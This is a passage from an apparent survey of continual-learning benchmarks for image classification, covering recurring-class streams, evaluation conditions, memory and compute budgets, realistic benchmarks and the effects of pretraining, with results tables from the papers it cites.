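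Kanagarajah and colleagues ran ReMix again three years later on the long-tailed stream, using a network pretrained on ImageNet for every method. ReMix averaged 28.76% accuracy over the 20 tasks. A method that kept the feature extractor frozen reached 27.80%, so ReMix gained only about one point from training on the stream. Storing more images in compressed form gave 35.72%, and their method, which adds artificial features of old classes, gave 39.42%. The gaps were similar on CORe50 with its ten object categories, where the frozen network reached 55.98% and their method reached 69.54%.

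Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more recent comparison in *IDER*. They gave the network a second input, either a label or an empty signal, and trained it so that feeding its own answer back in leaves the answer unchanged. When a new task arrives, they feed the current model's answer into a copy saved after the previous task and penalise any difference between the two models' answers. The table compares this addition with replay methods on the generalised version of CIFAR-100. SARL is a replay method that keeps the network's activity sparse. All networks started from random weights, and the figures are final average accuracies over five runs.

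| Accuracy (%) | Uniform, 200 stored | Uniform, 500 stored | Long-tailed, 200 stored | Long-tailed, 500 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | 16.34 | 28.76 | 19.55 | 20.02 |
| DER++ | 19.36 | 33.66 | 27.05 | 25.98 |
| SARL | 36.20 | 38.73 | 34.13 | 34.64 |
| Replay buffer with IDER | 26.66 | 40.54 | 30.04 | 35.92 |
| Joint training | 58.36 | 58.36 | 56.94 | 56.94 |

The long tail lowers the joint-training score by only 1.4 points, so the model can learn the rare classes well enough when all the data arrive together. With 500 stored images, the long tail lowers plain replay's score by 8.7 points and SARL's by 4.1. Most of the loss for these two methods therefore comes from imbalance combined with learning in stages.

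The buffer may be part of the reason. Raising it from 200 to 500 images adds 12.4 points to plain replay on the uniform stream but only half a point on the long-tailed one. Replay methods usually fill the buffer by random sampling, which reproduces the stream's imbalance, so much of the extra space goes to classes that already have plenty of examples. This does not explain why, in the table, plain replay and DER++ do better on the long-tailed stream than on the uniform one when the buffer holds only 200 images.

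#### A classifier that does not depend on the order

*GACL* avoids gradual training altogether. It passes each image through a frozen pretrained network and a fixed random layer, which produce a vector of features x. It writes the label as a vector y, with a 1 for the right class and zeros elsewhere. The output weights are then the solution of a least-squares problem, with a small constant γ for stability:

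$$\hat{W} = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} \sum_i x_i y_i^\top$$

Both sums run over all the training images so far, so their totals don't depend on which images came in which task. The method needs no stored images because it keeps the weights and the inverse matrix from the previous task and updates them with each new batch. A new class adds a column to the weights, while a returning class adds a term to its existing column. Earlier methods of this type assumed disjoint classes and lacked that term.

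The final weights are identical to those from fitting the output layer on all the data at once. On several datasets, *GACL* reports much higher accuracy than earlier methods that store no images, and higher accuracy than most replay methods. RanPAC relies on the same calculation, which probably explains why its accuracy barely changed across the 90 class orders Lai and colleagues tried.

This equivalence applies only to the output layer, so the method cannot learn features that the pretrained network lacks. It also does not correct for classes that are rare in the whole stream. In the hand-drawn example, the sums would contain 80 images of B and 10 of I whatever the order of the stream. Si-Blurry streams from balanced datasets are a favourable test for the method because each class ends with the same total. The two-level long-tailed streams described above are a harder test, and *Spectral-Aware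 Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions* extends the closed-form approach to them.

### Three similar names

General continual learning usually means learning from a stream with no marked task boundaries, whereas generalised class-incremental learning is defined by which classes arrive and in what amounts. A stream can be both. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* tests its method on Si-Blurry, which also fits the framework of Mi and colleagues. But generalised class-incremental methods can also rely on marked boundaries. Kanagarajah and colleagues made 60 passes through each task and rebuilt part of their model at every boundary, which a learner that isn't told the boundaries could not do.

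In versatile incremental learning, proposed by Park and colleagues, the next task may bring new classes in a familiar domain, familiar classes in a new domain, or new classes in a new domain, and the model does not know in advance which. If the wildlife camera were replaced by a night-vision model, for example, deer would return looking quite different. In the framework of Mi and colleagues, deer return in larger or smaller numbers but look much the same. Park and colleagues found that methods for class-incremental and domain-incremental learning both failed when the two kinds of change were mixed. Their method adds an output unit for a class if the model is much less accurate on that class in the new domain than in earlier ones.

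*General Incremental Learning with Domain-aware Categorical Representations* (2022) also lets classes and domains change together, but describes the change as a gradual shift in the distribution of classes and in the distribution of domains within each class. A class can therefore be unbalanced across domains, such as deer with many daytime photographs and few taken at night. The paper's method balances its stored images across classes and across the domains within each class.

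### Does recurrence make learning harder or easier?

*Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) argues that streams without returning classes make forgetting artificially severe, and that focusing on them has drawn attention away from other goals, such as using old knowledge to learn new classes faster. Several experiments support the claim about forgetting.

Hemati and colleagues trained a network on a stream of 500 small tasks from CIFAR-100. Most classes first appeared in the first quarter of the stream, and each then had a 20% chance of appearing in any later task. Under plain sequential training, the network at first forgot a class completely as soon as a task left it out. Later the drops became smaller, and accuracy on absent classes rose. After 100 tasks, plain training was about 25 points behind training with a replay buffer of 2,000 images. After 500 tasks the gap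 was 7 points, although plain training had no protection against forgetting except the return of classes in the stream.

Partial overlap between tasks has a similar effect. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2021) measures overlap as the average number of classes in each incoming batch of CIFAR-10 images. When this number rose from one to five, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 34.4% for plain replay and from 32.8% to 44.5% for ER-ACE, an improved replay method.

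Repetition in the stream also changes which methods perform well. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) points out that replay may lose some of its advantage when classes come back anyway. With their slot-based generator, Hemati and colleagues found that replay's lead shrank as the number of slots grew. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, LwF eventually overtook replay without storing any images. The other methods caught up only when repetition was heavy. Returning classes still differ from replay, because a learner can choose what to store and how often to use it but can't control when a class returns. A returning class may also bring new images that aren't in the replay buffer.

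The comparison by Liu, Li and colleagues gives a more mixed picture than the results so far, which suggest that generalised streams are easier. With 500 stored images, plain replay reached 23.41% on ordinary Split CIFAR-100, a third of the 71.15% from joint training. On the uniform generalised stream it reached 28.76%, about half of the joint score of 58.36%. Replay lost less from training in sequence, but the joint score was also lower, so the data were harder to learn from even all at once.

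Recurrence helps rare classes least. In another experiment, Hemati and colleagues made 90% of the CIFAR-100 classes appear in every task and gave the other 10% a one-in-ten chance of returning. The table shows accuracy at the end of the stream on all classes and on classes absent from the last task, which are all rare. The frequency-aware buffer gives more space to classes that have appeared less often.

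| Accuracy (%) | All classes | Absent classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 58.0 | 5.0 |
| Replay, random buffer | 57.7 | 11.4 |
| Replay, equal space per class | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| Replay, frequency-aware buffer | 60.8 | 52.2 |

Plain sequential training almost completely forgot the rare classes, yet its average accuracy looked as good as replay's. Ten rare classes out of 100 can lower the average by only a few points, however badly the model does on them, so a researcher who checked only the average might conclude that this stream needs no continual-learning method. When half the classes were rare, the averages also differed clearly, at 40.8% for plain training and 54.2% for the frequency-aware buffer.

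Recurrence makes the problem easier for classes that return often, but leaves it nearly as hard as class-incremental learning for those that rarely do. A benchmark with returning classes needs a separate score for the rare ones, because otherwise a method can score well by learning only the frequent ones.

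## Conditions for an informative test, and realism

On one of Hemati and colleagues' streams, plain sequential training looked as good as replay because the average hid the fact that ten classes had been almost forgotten. A benchmark's design can also hide failures. In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2018) argued that most tests at the time did this in ways that favoured weight regularisation. They proposed five conditions for a test and asked researchers to say when they drop one.

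### Five conditions

Farquhar and Gal wanted conditions that suit very different uses, such as a hospital refining a diagnosis system that another hospital trained on records it may not share, or a wind turbine controller adapting to seasonal changes in the weather. They explain their reasons using an imaginary Mars rover that keeps meeting new kinds of ground.

1. Later tasks resemble earlier ones closely enough that the model sometimes confidently mistakes new inputs for old classes. New terrain tends to look confusingly like terrain the rover knows.
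2. All tasks share one output head. The rover drives the same motors on every terrain.
3. The model receives no task labels at test time. If the rover could always tell rock from dust, it could keep a separate policy for each and might not need continual learning.
4. The model may not retrain on old tasks without limit. The rover would have to drive back to practise on ground it has left, and privacy law may stop a hospital from keeping even a few records.
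5. There are more than two tasks. EWC estimates which weights matter at one point in the space of weights, and the estimate may be wrong once several tasks have moved the network far away.

Class-incremental Split MNIST meets all five, and Farquhar and Gal recommend it as a simple baseline that researchers can adapt to harder datasets.

### The same digits with one condition removed

To show that the conditions matter, they ran several methods on Split MNIST and then dropped conditions. Two of the methods, EWC and variational continual learning (VCL), use weight regularisation. VCL learns a probability distribution for each weight and uses the distribution from one task as its starting assumption for the next. They also ran VCL with 40 stored examples per task, and a form of generative replay that trains an image generator on each digit.

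When all five conditions held, EWC and VCL without stored examples classified only the latest pair of digits correctly. VCL did better with stored examples, but the examples appeared to account for all of the gain. Generative replay reached 96% accuracy. The results differed in the other versions.

| Version | Condition dropped | Does it separate the methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | None | Yes |
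| Separate output heads | Shared head, no task labels | No, all do well |
| One head, other tasks' outputs masked at test time | No task labels | No, all do well |
| Whole sequence repeated five times | No unlimited retraining | Yes |
| First two tasks only | More than two tasks | Not VCL with stored examples from generative replay |

Training is identical in the masked and class-incremental versions, so the same network can appear to fail the class-incremental test and succeed in the masked one. Separate heads break two conditions, but the masked version shows that the task label alone is enough to hide the failure.

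Repeating the sequence did not hide anything. The ban on retraining therefore rests on what applications allow, and this experiment gives no reason to think that dropping it makes a benchmark misleading. (The repeated version used 10 training passes per task instead of 120.)

Replacing the MNIST digits with the harder Fashion-MNIST lowered accuracy, but tests with separate heads and masked outputs still did not distinguish between the methods. Farquhar and Gal warn against moving to more complex datasets before the experiments are sound.

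### Why Permuted MNIST flatters weight regularisation

Permuted MNIST meets the last four conditions when researchers run it with one head and no task labels. It fails the first, because a scrambled digit looks nothing like the digits in any earlier task.

The resemblance matters because of how training starts on a new task. A method such as EWC or VCL minimises the sum of two terms, the error on the new data and a penalty for moving away from the old weights. The error term changes the score of class k in proportion to

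$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $o_k$ is the score, $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class k, and $y_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the network is 99% sure that its first 7 is a 1, training pushes the score for 1 down with a strength of 0.99. If it gives the 1 only a 10% chance, the push is 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore overwrite old knowledge quickly, while the penalty takes no account of how wrong the new predictions are.

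Farquhar and Gal checked this with VCL on pairs of tasks. In the split pair, the network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. In the permuted pair, it learned ordinary digits and then scrambled ones. Early in the second task, they measured the entropy of its predictions, which is 0 when the network is certain. The average was 0.003 on the split pair and 0.453 on the permuted one. Even 0.453 is far below the entropy of a uniform prediction over ten digits, which is about 2.3. Over 100 runs, the error term's gradient at the last layer was much larger on the split pair, both in absolute terms and relative to the penalty's gradient.

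The size of the penalty is probably not the whole explanation, since multiplying it by 10, 100 or 1,000 on class-incremental Split MNIST did not significantly improve accuracy. The penalty may also push the weights in the wrong direction.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of methods. On Permuted MNIST, VCL did well without stored examples, and training on the stored examples without VCL's protection against forgetting did badly. On class-incremental Split MNIST, performance depended on the stored examples, and VCL alone failed.

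Hsu and colleagues' EWC scores only partly fit this account. When the network had all its output units from the start, EWC did well on class-incremental Permuted MNIST and failed on class-incremental Split MNIST. But EWC also did badly on Permuted MNIST when the network gained output units task by task, so a lack of resemblance does not guarantee a flattering score.

### What each scenario guarantees

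The choice of scenario settles at most two of the five conditions. The designer has to settle the rest.

| Condition | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resemble each other | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Depends on the data |
| Shared output head | Usually not met | Normally met | Normally met |
| No task labels at test time | Never met | Met | Met |
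| No unlimited retraining | Depends on the storage rule | Depends on the storage rule | Depends on the storage rule |
| More than two tasks | Designer's choice | Designer's choice | Designer's choice |

One version of *LifeLonger* has a shared head and no task labels, but its four medical collections probably don't resemble each other enough for an informative test, because a blood cell hardly looks like an abdominal scan. Task-incremental benchmarks provide task labels by definition, so they are a poor test of whether a method can tell old classes from new ones. Van de Ven and colleagues still value them for measuring how well learning one task helps with others.

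Farquhar and Gal also list further wishes, which most benchmarks ignored:

- boundaries between tasks that the model is not told about;
- tasks that change continuously;
- tasks that overlap, as in generalised class-incremental streams;
- much longer sequences;
- limits on time, computation and memory;
- formal privacy guarantees.

One experiment tested whether a model could find task boundaries itself. A model trained with generative replay became suddenly uncertain whenever a new task began, so a simple threshold on uncertainty could detect the change. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, generative replay scored 1 for how well its uncertainty separated tasks it had learned from tasks it had not. VCL scored 0.76 because it had also become uncertain about tasks it had learned and forgotten.

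### Limits on memory and computation

Researchers limit memory far more often than computation. In *Continual Learning*, Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) examined 77 papers from four conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three restricted how many examples a method could store, and most used methods that stored none. More than half had no discussion of how much computation the methods needed.

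The right limits on memory and computation depend on the use. A robot vacuum that adapts to one home has little memory or computing power. A company that corrects outdated facts in a large model may still have all its training data, and mainly wants to avoid paying for full retraining. A benchmark that allows 2,000 stored images and unlimited training fits neither case well.

#### Counting the model as memory

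A limit on stored images also doesn't count anything else a method stores. Zhou and colleagues warn in their survey that comparisons may be unfair if they ignore the memory models take up, and they compare methods under the same total memory budget.

Comparing DER with a plain replay method favours DER if both store 2,000 images, because DER also adds a feature extractor for each task. A CIFAR-100 image takes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 bytes. A network with half a million four-byte weights takes two million bytes, as much as about 650 images. (The title of *A Model or 603 Exemplars* refers to an exchange of this kind.) With feature extractors of that size, DER would hold nine more networks than the replay method after ten tasks. They would take as much memory as nearly 5,900 images, almost three times the usual buffer of 2,000.

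#### A compute limit that changes the ranking

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, reversed the usual limits by letting methods store every example but fixing the amount of training at each step. They argue that this is closer to the situation of large internet services, because storage is cheap. At the cloud prices they quote, storing the whole CLEAR dataset costs at most 6 cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100.

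In the main experiments, a network that had already learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet received 1.2 million images of 1,000 further classes, in 20 steps of 60,000. Each step allowed 400 weight updates on 1,500 images each, or 600,000 images in total. By the fifth step, 1.5 million images were stored, so the network could revisit only 40% of them in that step. By the last step, it could revisit only 25%.

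The baseline drew its training images at random from everything stored. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues compared it with established ways of choosing images, four kinds of distillation and several corrections of the output layer. None beat the baseline. Its lead grew as the budget shrank, and the result held when they divided the stream into 200 steps. Training only the last layer could close the gap only when the network started from a strong pretrained model.

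In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, which limits stored images but allows many passes through each task, iCaRL clearly beat a plain replay buffer. The two studies use different datasets, and Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues both removed the memory limit and added a compute limit, so the reversal cannot be attributed to computation alone. It still shows that a claim to beat replay is incomplete unless it states both the memory and compute budgets.

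A fixed budget is one way to account for the resources a method uses. Farquhar and Gal prefer to plot accuracy against training time for many settings of each method. On class-incremental Split MNIST, VCL with stored examples took about 7 minutes. Generative replay took 52 minutes to reach 96% accuracy, most of it spent training the image generators. A cut-down version took 10 minutes and reached 90%, still better than VCL. A table giving only the best accuracy and its running time would make generative replay look much slower than it has to be.

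*Benchmarking Continual Learning from Cognitive Perspectives* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes efficiency one of three formal criteria and varies both the buffer size and the number of training passes. Across eight benchmarks, no method met all three criteria. Most methods lost little accuracy when limited to a single pass through the data, so some of the training time in published comparisons may have little benefit.

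### The case for realistic benchmarks

A benchmark can meet all five conditions, with sensible budgets, and still resemble no problem outside the laboratory. Critics of split datasets object to the kind of change these datasets contain, the data used for testing, and the focus on classification.

#### Extreme change

*CLAD* (Verwimp, Yang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed continual-learning papers from three 2021 conferences and found 188 classification experiments. Of these, 90% split an ordinary dataset at random so that each class appeared in only one task. Another 8.5% changed the inputs and kept the labels the same, and only 1.5% included more gradual change. Most experiments therefore tested the extreme case in which tasks share no classes, although real streams mostly lie somewhere between the extremes.

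The CLAD-C benchmark takes its stream from cameras on cars in Chinese cities. It contains 22,249 images of objects in six categories, in the order the cars passed them over three days and nights. The change from day to night is gradual, the change from motorway to city street is almost sudden, and pedestrians become scarce on motorways and after dark. The model sees the stream once, without task boundaries. At each switch between day and night, the score is the mean of the accuracies for each category, so that cars, the most common category, do not dominate it.

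Plain sequential training scored 36.8, while a replay buffer of 1,000 images that repeats rare categories more often scored 53.5. The accuracy of both varied with what the cars had recently passed.

The survey is good evidence of what researchers test, but it does not show that their conclusions would differ on a more typical stream. Showing that would require running the same methods on both kinds of stream.

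#### Testing on the period just learned

*The CLEAR Benchmark* uses photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Its designers sorted 7.8 million of them by date, divided them into 11 periods and labelled 3,300 images in each of the last ten. The classes are ten subjects whose appearance changes over time, such as cameras, computers and cosplay, plus a background class. The benchmark is domain-incremental because the classes stay the same while their appearance changes.

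Most benchmarks test a model on images from the same source as its latest training data, but a model in real use has to handle images that arrive later. The researchers therefore tested each model on held-out images from the period it had just learned and on images from the next period. The table shows six of the methods, all trained from random weights.

| Accuracy (%) | Same period | Next period |
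|---|---|---|
| LwF | 77.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay buffer | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| EWC | 76.6 | 74.3 |
| A-GEM | 76.2 | 73.6 |
| SI | 76.0 | 73.6 |
| GDumb | 66.0 | 64.3 |

Every method scored 1.7 to 2.6 points lower on the next period, so the usual test does inflate scores. The inflation is small, though, and the methods rank in the same order apart from a tie between A-GEM and SI. The objection therefore matters much more for estimating how accurate a deployed model will be than for comparing methods. The loss grows over longer gaps. One model with pretrained features scored about 90% on its own period and 82% on a period nine steps later.

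The proposed remedy is a "streaming" protocol, in which the model trains on all the labelled images of one period, is tested on all the images of the next, and then trains on those. No images are set aside for testing, so each period supplies 3,300 training images instead of 2,310. The disadvantage is that no unseen images remain from old periods to test how well the model remembers them.

Whether forgetting matters depends on how much weight past data gets. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues describe a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017 and then updated with newer articles. After the update, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by 10% on articles from 2018 and 2019 but rose by 5% on those from earlier years. If every year counts equally, the update made the model worse on average.

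On CLEAR, favouring recent data in the replay buffer improved accuracy on past periods as well as the next one. A model trained only on a buffer that favoured recent images reached 72.7% on the next period and 75.8% on past ones, compared with 67.7% and 70.0% when the buffer sampled all periods equally. In a class-incremental benchmark, where old classes never return, a buffer that favoured recent data would lose old examples that the model still needs.

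#### Beyond classification

In *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) use examples to argue that methods developed on split datasets depend on features that other problems lack.

A common way to describe a facial expression is to record which of 12 facial muscle regions are active. If every combination of regions counts as a class, there are $2^{12}$ = 4,096 classes. With 32 regions there would be about 4.3 billion, and most would have no images. iCaRL chooses its stored images to match the average of each class, which cannot be computed for a class with no images.

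In another example, a robot arm has to keep its hand on the surface of an imaginary sphere to avoid collisions. EWC keeps the weights near their old values, on the assumption that the outputs will then remain acceptable. But a small change in the weights can move the hand off the surface, and a position slightly off it may be as dangerous as one far away.

Another robot has to push boxes whose contents are arranged differently each time. The centre of mass can lie anywhere in the box, so there are no separate tasks to identify. Keeping the model's behaviour the same on all old examples would also be a mistake, because the model may have learned some of them poorly from few attempts, and some "forgetting" would improve it.

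These are arguments about how the methods work. Mitchell and colleagues did not run the methods on the problems. The examples also do not challenge every method equally. For instance, a plain replay buffer filled at random needs no class averages, although it still has to store enough varied examples.

### What controlled splits are good for

Critics of the standard set-up acknowledge its strengths. Mitchell and colleagues accept that it is reproducible, transparent and simple. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* predicts that it will remain useful because it lets researchers try ideas quickly on large existing datasets, but attributes many of the field's problems to the assumption of disjoint classes. Korte and colleagues call split benchmarks "controlled instruments" and credit them with much of what researchers reliably know about forgetting.

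Control lets an experimenter change one thing at a time. Farquhar and Gal kept the images, their order and the training the same, so they could show that task labels hide the failure of EWC and VCL. The published results on CLAD-C don't separate causes in this way. Replay gained 16.7 points there, but the buffer both re-exposed the model to past conditions and balanced the categories, and night, weather and road type changed along with the mix of objects. Korte and colleagues found the same problem in the benchmarks they reviewed, none of which varied how abruptly the data changed while holding constant how often the model could revisit them.

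Tuning can also be expensive. Cha and Cho's procedure takes 150 training sequences per method for each dataset and split. At $100 a run, that would cost $15,000 per method on CLEAR. Researchers without such a budget would have to tune less carefully or run fewer repeats. They cannot repeat runs in different orders if the stream must stay in chronological order.

The reply justifies using split benchmarks to find out why a method fails. It gives less support to the common practice of calling a method the best in continual learning after testing it only on splits, which is Mitchell and colleagues' main complaint. EWC is near the bottom of most class-incremental tables but ranked third of the six methods in the CLEAR table. The difference may be due more to the scenario than to realism, since CLEAR keeps its labels fixed and class-incremental splits are a poor guide to performance with fixed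 labels.

Controlled tests can also use large or natural datasets. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues streamed the same 1.2 million images once in random order and once class by class, with the same network and compute budget. No other method they tested beat random sampling from memory on either stream, so its success did not depend on whether the classes arrived separately. They then repeated the comparison on landmark photographs in upload order, where the data change naturally, and got the same result.

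## Models pretrained before the first task

In the compute-limited experiments of Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, the network had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet before the stream began. Much recent class-incremental research goes further and starts from a public model trained on millions of images. The usual choice is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other. One version was trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million photographs in some 21,000 classes. Another was trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1K.

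A pretrained model may already be familiar with a class that is new to the sequence. For example, apples may first appear in task 7 of Split CIFAR-100, but the model has probably seen many photographs of apples during pretraining. A high score can then mean that the model learned apples without forgetting the earlier classes, or only that training on the sequence did little damage to what it already knew.

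### Scores with and without pretraining

The table compares 2026 results on Split CIFAR-100. The scores from random weights are for BiCyc, the method in *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026). BiCyc stores no images and learns to convert old class averages into the features of the updated network. *Miles* (2026) adds small trainable modules for each task to a frozen ViT-B/16. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) used DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, in one of its tests.

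| Start and method | Tasks | Final accuracy (%) | Average incremental accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, BiCyc | 10 | 50.6 | 63.2 |
| Random weights, BiCyc | 20 | 41.5 | 56.5 |
| Pretrained, plain sequential | 10 | 70.36 | 79.24 |
| Pretrained, plain sequential | 50 | 29.22 | 45.03 |
| Pretrained, *Miles* | 10 | 89.82 | 93.93 |
| Pretrained, *Miles* | 50 | 86.91 | 91.90 |
| Pretrained, DINOv2 | 20 | 91.54 | 95.05 |
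| Pretrained, joint training | – | 92.94 | – |

On ten tasks, plain sequential training from the pretrained model finished almost 20 points above BiCyc, although it had no protection against forgetting. Its 70.36% is about what Zhao, Xiao and colleagues got from joint training without pretraining. Pretraining does not explain the whole gap, because ViT-B/16 is also a much larger network than BiCyc's. Forgetting has not gone away either, since the same plain training collapsed on 50 tasks. (The 93.93% in the table exceeds the joint score only because it averages in the easier early stages.)

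On ImageNet-R, which shows 200 ImageNet classes as cartoons, paintings and other artistic renderings, the DINOv2 version reached 83.62% after 20 tasks. *Continual Adapter Tuning with Semantic Shift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) had reached 79.38%. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* ran its from-scratch tests on Tiny ImageNet and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so there is no direct comparison with random weights on ImageNet-R. *DRDN* (2026), which trains vision transformers from scratch, leaves pretrained methods out of its comparisons because their starting conditions differ.

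Pretraining may also narrow the differences between methods. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* compared seven methods over ten tasks. On the ImageNet subset, where the methods started from random weights, forgetting ranged from 18.2 to 44.6 points. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, they started from a pretrained network and forgetting ranged from 10.7 to 16.5 points. The paper attributes this to the very low learning rate researchers usually use for pretrained layers, which keeps the features from drifting much. The datasets also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

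### Familiar classes and familiar images

Pretraining data can share classes, images or both with a benchmark. Splits of ImageNet share both with ImageNet pretraining data. *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2023) calls it meaningless to use such splits to test models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and *Adapter Merging with Centroid Prototype Mapping for Scalable Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) excludes ImageNet for the same reason.

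Other datasets avoid the overlap only in part. *Miles* argues that its six datasets prevent leakage because none of them is in the pretraining data. That rules out repeated images, but two of the six, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, take their classes from ImageNet. The overlap is clearest in *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* (2026), which tests ImageNet-R with a model pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Before the first task, that model had already trained on photographs of all 200 classes under the same labels. Adding the classes in stages then mostly tests whether the model can recognise a cartoon goldfish after training on photographs of goldfish, which resembles the change of style in a domain-incremental benchmark.

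*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) tested a version of CLIP on the ImageNet validation images and found that accuracy was about 14 points higher on the images found to have leaked into its pretraining data than on the others. Part of this gap could be because images that circulate widely online are easier to recognise, but the gap is large compared with the few points that separate most published methods.

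According to *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (2025), researchers often train incremental models from scratch because the pretraining classes may overlap with those in the benchmark. The paper's method, which learns new classes from unlabelled images, did slightly worse with ImageNet pretraining than without it on three datasets (cars, aircraft and pets).

### A frozen model with class averages

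The simplest way to find out how much of a score comes from pretraining is to stop the model from learning anything else. SimpleCIL, the baseline of Zhou, Cai and colleagues, freezes the whole pretrained network φ. When a class c arrives, it averages the features of that class's $n_c$ training images:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i)$$

Each test image is assigned to the class whose average feature vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's own features. No training takes place. Each average depends only on its own class, so the final accuracy does not depend on the number of tasks or the order in which the classes arrive.

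The table compares SimpleCIL with methods that do train, all starting from a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects, which ImageNet models often misclassify. APER, the paper's own method, trains only on the first task. It then freezes the adapted network, concatenates its features with those of the original network, and classifies using the class averages of the combined features.

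| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 79.93 | 56.25 | 59.22 | 38.48 | 52.19 |
| CODA-Prompt | 81.96 | 73.37 | 55.08 | 36.47 | 53.29 |
| LAE | 87.62 | 77.78 | 63.17 | 46.41 | 50.57 |
| SimpleCIL | 81.26 | 86.73 | 54.55 | 49.44 | 53.59 |
| APER, with adapter | 85.15 | 86.73 | 64.33 | 49.57 | 55.24 |

On CUB-200, SimpleCIL beat L2P by 30 points, and adapting the network gave no further improvement. The pretrained features already separated the bird species, so training on this benchmark can improve accuracy only slightly but can reduce it a lot. ImageNet-R is the only dataset where all three trained methods beat SimpleCIL, and it is also where APER's first round of training helped most.

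On CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, Zhou, Cai and colleagues also compared SimpleCIL with training the whole network in sequence. Sequential training was better on the newest classes but worse on the old ones. Its final accuracy was 20.17%, lower than the 29.22% in *Miles* on a longer sequence of 50 tasks. The two studies report different learning rates, 0.01 and 0.001, which may explain much of the gap. A large improvement over sequential training is therefore weak evidence for a method on such benchmarks, whereas the frozen SimpleCIL baseline has no training settings to choose badly.

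Frozen models are now standard in the field. *SPARCL* (2026) keeps its ViT-B/16 frozen throughout, and *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) includes SimpleCIL and RanPAC among its baselines.

### Random features and one class per task

A second baseline takes away pretraining as well. RanDumb, by Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, works as follows:

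1. Turn the image into a list of pixel values, 3,072 of them for a CIFAR image.
2. Multiply the list by random numbers that never change, and take sines and cosines of the results. This gives about 25,000 features φ(x).
3. Keep a running average $\mu_c$ of the features of each class, and one covariance matrix S for all classes, which records how the features vary together.
4. Assign a test image to the class with the smallest distance

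$$(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top S^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The method processes each image once (plus a mirrored copy, for photographs) and stores no images. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues compared it with trained networks on sequences that add one class at a time and allow a single pass through the data. PEC was the best earlier method, and the generative classifier is by van de Ven and colleagues.

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
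|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier | 84.0 | 42.7 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| PEC | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| RanDumb | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| Joint training, one pass | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

Random features beat the best learned features on three of the four datasets. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues conclude that continual methods learn poor features under these conditions, and that the benchmarks may be too restrictive for studying feature learning. The last row supports the second conclusion on CIFAR-100, where even joint training with one pass beats random features by only 4.4 points. That leaves little room for any method to show that it learned useful features. On CIFAR-10 the gap is 18.6 points, and PEC closed a little of it.

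RanDumb's advantage does not extend to long training or large buffers. After 200 passes through each task, BiCyc scored 50.6% on CIFAR-100, 22 points above RanDumb. GDumb also beat RanDumb on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images, scoring 61.2%. Random features are a useful check on single-pass benchmarks with little or no storage, where any method that learns features ought to beat them.

Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues then replaced the random features with those of a frozen ViT-B/16 and kept the same classifier. The sequence began with two classes and added one at a time. Most prompt methods collapsed. SLCA, which keeps fine-tuning the pretrained network, tied with the frozen model on CIFAR-100 at 86.8%. It scored lower on ImageNet-R, with 54.2% against the frozen model's 64.9%, and on Stanford Cars, with 18.2% against 67.1%.

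Their explanation is that a prompt trained to separate 20 or 50 classes produces features that also suit later classes, while a prompt trained on two does not. This fits the scores in *Miles*, where CODA-Prompt's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 84.44% with ten classes per task and 55.66% with two. The usual ten-class split therefore hides prompt methods' dependence on tasks with many classes, much as a large first task does for networks trained from scratch.

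### Remedies

#### Test sets far from the pretraining data

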